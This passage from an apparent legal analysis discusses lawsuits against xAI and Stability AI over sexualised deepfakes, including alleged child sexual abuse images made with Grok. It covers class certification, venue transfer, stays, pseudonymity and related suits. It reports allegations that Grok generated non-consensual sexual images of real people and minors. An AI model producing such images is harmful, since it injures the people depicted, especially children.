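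A representative's claim must also be typical of the class. In *Hanon v. Dataproducts* (1992), the Ninth Circuit warned against choosing someone whose unique problems could become the focus of the case. Does 1 to 3 would have to spend much of their time proving which model made their pictures. Doe 4 was an adult when her stepfather allegedly made the pictures of her, so her claim to the flat $150,000 is in doubt. Doe 5 seems the safest choice, if she was still a minor when her classmate's relative altered her graduation photograph.

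The lawyers could also have a conflict of interest, because for one class they would want to show that the friend's app ran on Grok, and for the other that it ran on Stable Diffusion. The judge could deal with this by appointing separate lawyers for each class.

### The other San Jose case

The three procedural disputes reported so far, about Texas, a pause and the plaintiffs' names, arose in a different lawsuit. That lawsuit has almost the same title, *Doe v. X.AI Corp.*, and is before Judge P. Casey Pitts in the same courthouse.

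| | The Tennessee plaintiffs' case | The other case |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 5:26-cv-02246 | 5:26-cv-00772 |
| Filed | March 2026 | January 2026 |
| Defendants | xAI and, since July, Stability AI | xAI |
| Plaintiffs | Five people shown as minors | Three X users and one person whose childhood photographs her father allegedly altered |
| Where the pictures first appeared | In private, before the makers allegedly traded them | Mostly in public posts by Grok's account on X |
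| Main claims | Masha's Law, trafficking and state law | State law, including product defects, defamation and invasion of privacy |

The claims listed for the other case come from Bloomberg Government's description of the original complaint. The lawyers in that case had amended the complaint by 1 May, according to MLex's *X.AI faces amended US claims over Grok deepfakes* (2026).

### The attempt to move the case to Texas

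Since November 2024, X's terms of service have required users to bring lawsuits in the Northern District of Texas. xAI argued that the three X users in the other case had accepted this requirement. KQED reports that each had clicked a "Got it" button on two notices and kept using X. The users' lawyers replied that xAI had produced no screenshot of the sign-up screens and that one of the accounts dated from 2009, when the terms did not bind users to later versions.

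X's headquarters is not in the district it chose, and Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told KQED that the company was engaged in "a form of judge shopping". Reed O'Connor, one of the district's few judges in Fort Worth, dismissed a proposed class action against X in February 2026. The plaintiff, who sold content on OnlyFans, had sued under a revenge-porn law after someone shared his photographs on X. Law360's *Doe v. X Corp. et al* reports that he lost because his images had not been "produced" by fraud or misrepresentation, as the law required for damages. That reason comes from the wording of one statute, so the case is weak evidence that Texas judges favour Musk's companies.

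Judges in northern California have often enforced X's clause. One did so in *Anthony Trupia v. X Corp., et al* (2026), though the plaintiff had not opposed the move. But on 28 September 2026, Judge Pitts declined to send the Grok case to Texas, according to Law360.

Six weeks earlier, another San Jose judge, Beth Labson Freeman, had refused to transfer *Skaggs v. X.AI*, a privacy suit by a Grok user. Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* reports that neither Grok's sign-up page nor its chat screen made the terms conspicuous enough. The notice was in small grey and white type at the bottom of a black screen. Freeman rejected xAI's description of it, saying that "calling something 'a prominent banner' does not make it so" (PPC Land, 2026). Her ruling concerned Grok's terms, not X's, so a win or loss over one set of terms may not carry over to the other.

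The argument is much weaker against the Tennessee plaintiffs, because their claims do not arise from anything they did on X or Grok. According to WPLN, the friend who allegedly made their pictures did not use X or the Grok chatbot either. Even if he had, his acceptance of the terms would not bind the girls. Some plaintiffs may have their own X accounts, but xAI would have to argue that a clause about using X covers pictures made elsewhere. California also lets minors cancel most contracts.

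xAI could instead ask for a transfer on grounds of convenience, which does not require a contract. The March complaint places the case in San Jose mainly because xAI had its headquarters in Palo Alto, and the company is now based in Austin. If a judge cared most about witnesses, though, Tennessee would have a better claim than Texas to the first three plaintiffs' case, since the families, the police and probably the phone are there.

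A move to Texas could help the plaintiffs on one issue. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, held in *Mecham* that the First Amendment does not protect morphed images, while the Ninth Circuit has not decided the question. But the plaintiffs would lose the benefit of a binding Ninth Circuit ruling that lets victims sue over late reports to NCMEC.

### The request for a pause

xAI also asked Judge Pitts to pause the other case during related criminal proceedings. The father of one plaintiff had been arrested on CSAM charges, which is probably what the company had in mind. Pitts refused this request on 28 September too.

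The Tennessee plaintiffs should take little comfort from his decision, because the trafficking law behind their count IV has its own rule on pauses. In the Ninth Circuit, the judge must pause the suit if three things are true:

1. a criminal case or investigation is pending;
2. it concerns the same events as the lawsuit; and
3. the person suing is the victim in both.

Trial courts have held that the accused does not have to be a defendant in the lawsuit. The criminal cases against Doe 1's friend and the man accused over Doe 5's photograph could therefore be enough, if they are still open and cover the plaintiffs' pictures. The stepfather's death ended any prosecution of him over Doe 4's images, but an investigation into the people he traded with might still count.

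The plaintiffs could reduce this risk by dropping count IV, which is weak anyway. But a similar rule for injuries to children, 18 U.S.C. § 3509(k), could still apply to the plaintiffs who are minors.

A pause could help the plaintiffs if the friend pleaded guilty or went to trial, because the criminal case might then establish which app he used. But the pause would also delay their access to xAI's and Stability AI's records, and to the unnamed app's owner, who has less reason than either company to keep old logs.

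### The attempt to make the plaintiffs use their names

Federal rules normally require a complaint to name everyone who is suing. In the other San Jose case, the judge initially allowed a pseudonym, and xAI asked the court to reverse that order. Its lawyers wrote in May that there was "nothing inherently stigmatizing" about revealing that a deepfake existed if the picture stayed sealed, according to *xAI Asks Court to Strip Alleged Grok Deepfake Nudes Victims of Anonymity*. In a June brief, they argued that using real names would serve the public interest and raise no privacy concerns, according to Mealey's *Entities Behind Grok AI Contest Need For Pseudonymity In Deepfake Suit* (2026).

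This argument is poor because once a woman's name is public, anyone can search for the picture, and people who had never seen it would learn that it exists. Judge Pitts rejected xAI's request on 30 July. *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* (Kim, 2026) reports that he found the plaintiffs' fears of harm and retaliation reasonable. Those are among the factors the Ninth Circuit set out in *Does I thru XXIII v. Advanced Textile* (2000), along with the plaintiffs' vulnerability, any unfairness to the other side and the public interest.

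The Tennessee plaintiffs have an even stronger case for anonymity. Federal rules limit minors' names in court papers to initials. Doe 1 is no longer a minor, but publishing her name could help people identify the other girls from her school. Doe 2 fears retaliation for helping the police. The files allegedly included first names and the school's name, so adding a surname from a court record could give a stalker enough information to find one of the plaintiffs.

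A pseudonym need not hamper xAI's defence, because a judge can order the plaintiffs to give the company their names in confidence.

### Whether the two cases have been joined

The two San Jose cases may now share lead counsel, but public reports do not establish that a judge has joined them. In August, *Two firms take on AI-generated child sexual abuse material* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that two law firms had asked to lead litigation in San Jose. They were apparently Lieff Cabraser, which represents the Tennessee plaintiffs, and Beasley Allen. Berger Montague, which filed the other case, has since become interim class counsel in a class action over Grok, so it acts for the proposed class until the judge decides whether to certify it. The firm also lists a Daily Journal article of 26 October headlined "4 Firms Tapped to Lead Grok Deepfake Litigation".

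Judges usually appoint several firms when lawsuits overlap, so that headline suggests some kind of coordination, but it does not show that the Tennessee case is included. The court could also have "related" the cases, which would put them before the same judge but keep them separate. If it consolidated them, the lead lawyers might file one new complaint to replace both.

Even if the cases stay separate, one could affect the other. The original complaint in the other case proposed a class of everyone Grok had shown in a sexualised image without their consent. That would include nearly everyone in the Tennessee plaintiffs' class against xAI. A settlement in the other case could therefore give up the children's claims under Masha's Law, which are worth far more than most of the adults' claims, unless the lawyers excluded them or negotiated a separate sum for them.

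### Other lawsuits over Grok's images

Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York in January 2026. Some of the sexual images in her case were allegedly based on pictures of her as a child, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal* (2026). The judge denied her request for an immediate order against xAI and later sent the case to Texas. Unlike the Tennessee plaintiffs, she had used X and conceded that she had seen its terms. Mealey's reports that in July the judge refused to delay the transfer while she asked an appeals court to stop it. xAI has also sued her in Texas for breaking the terms by suing in New York, and in August it asked the court there to let that suit proceed, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*.

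A proposed class action filed in northern California in August 2026 concerns children who were actually abused. The lead plaintiff is a survivor whose abuser recorded the abuse and put it online. CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos* (2026) reports that she is suing under Masha's Law, alleging that xAI trained Grok on such recordings and that Grok has generated new images of her. Part of the argument is that xAI treats posts on X as training material, so it probably took in any CSAM that users had posted there. This is plausible but does not show that xAI failed to filter out the recordings of her.

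Her lawyers also say that known hash values of her files have turned up in Grok's deepfakes. A newly generated picture would not normally match an old hash, so a match would be better evidence of a reposted original than of a deepfake. No ruling has been reported in the case. Class members would be easier to find than in the Tennessee case, since the FBI and NCMEC already notify many identified victims when their files turn up.

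An Arkansas family sued xAI and X Corp. in federal court in Little Rock in July. According to Potts Law Firm (2026), which represents the family, the lawsuit alleges that someone used xAI's technology to turn real photographs of the family's child into CSAM, and a criminal case against the alleged maker is under way. The family seeks damages only for itself, which supports xAI's likely argument that victims who know about the images of them do not need a class action. No result has been reported.

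On 23 November, AP's *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reported that two Democratic attorneys general were suing several of Musk's companies, including xAI, over Grok's sexualised images. Both suits are too new to have a reported ruling. A state attorney general does not need a judge to certify a class, so the courts could consider Grok's design without having to identify victims or choose class representatives. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has also opened an investigation.

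Abroad, an Amsterdam court ordered daily fines over Grok's image generation, the European Commission widened its investigation of X to include Grok, and Canada's privacy commissioner found that the company lacked proper safeguards.

In Minnesota, xAI is the plaintiff, arguing that a state law against nudification technology violates the First Amendment. The law carries fines of up to $500,000 for each violation. A federal judge refused to block it on 31 July, the day before it took effect, and again on 4 September, according to *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). The law remains in force while xAI's challenge continues.
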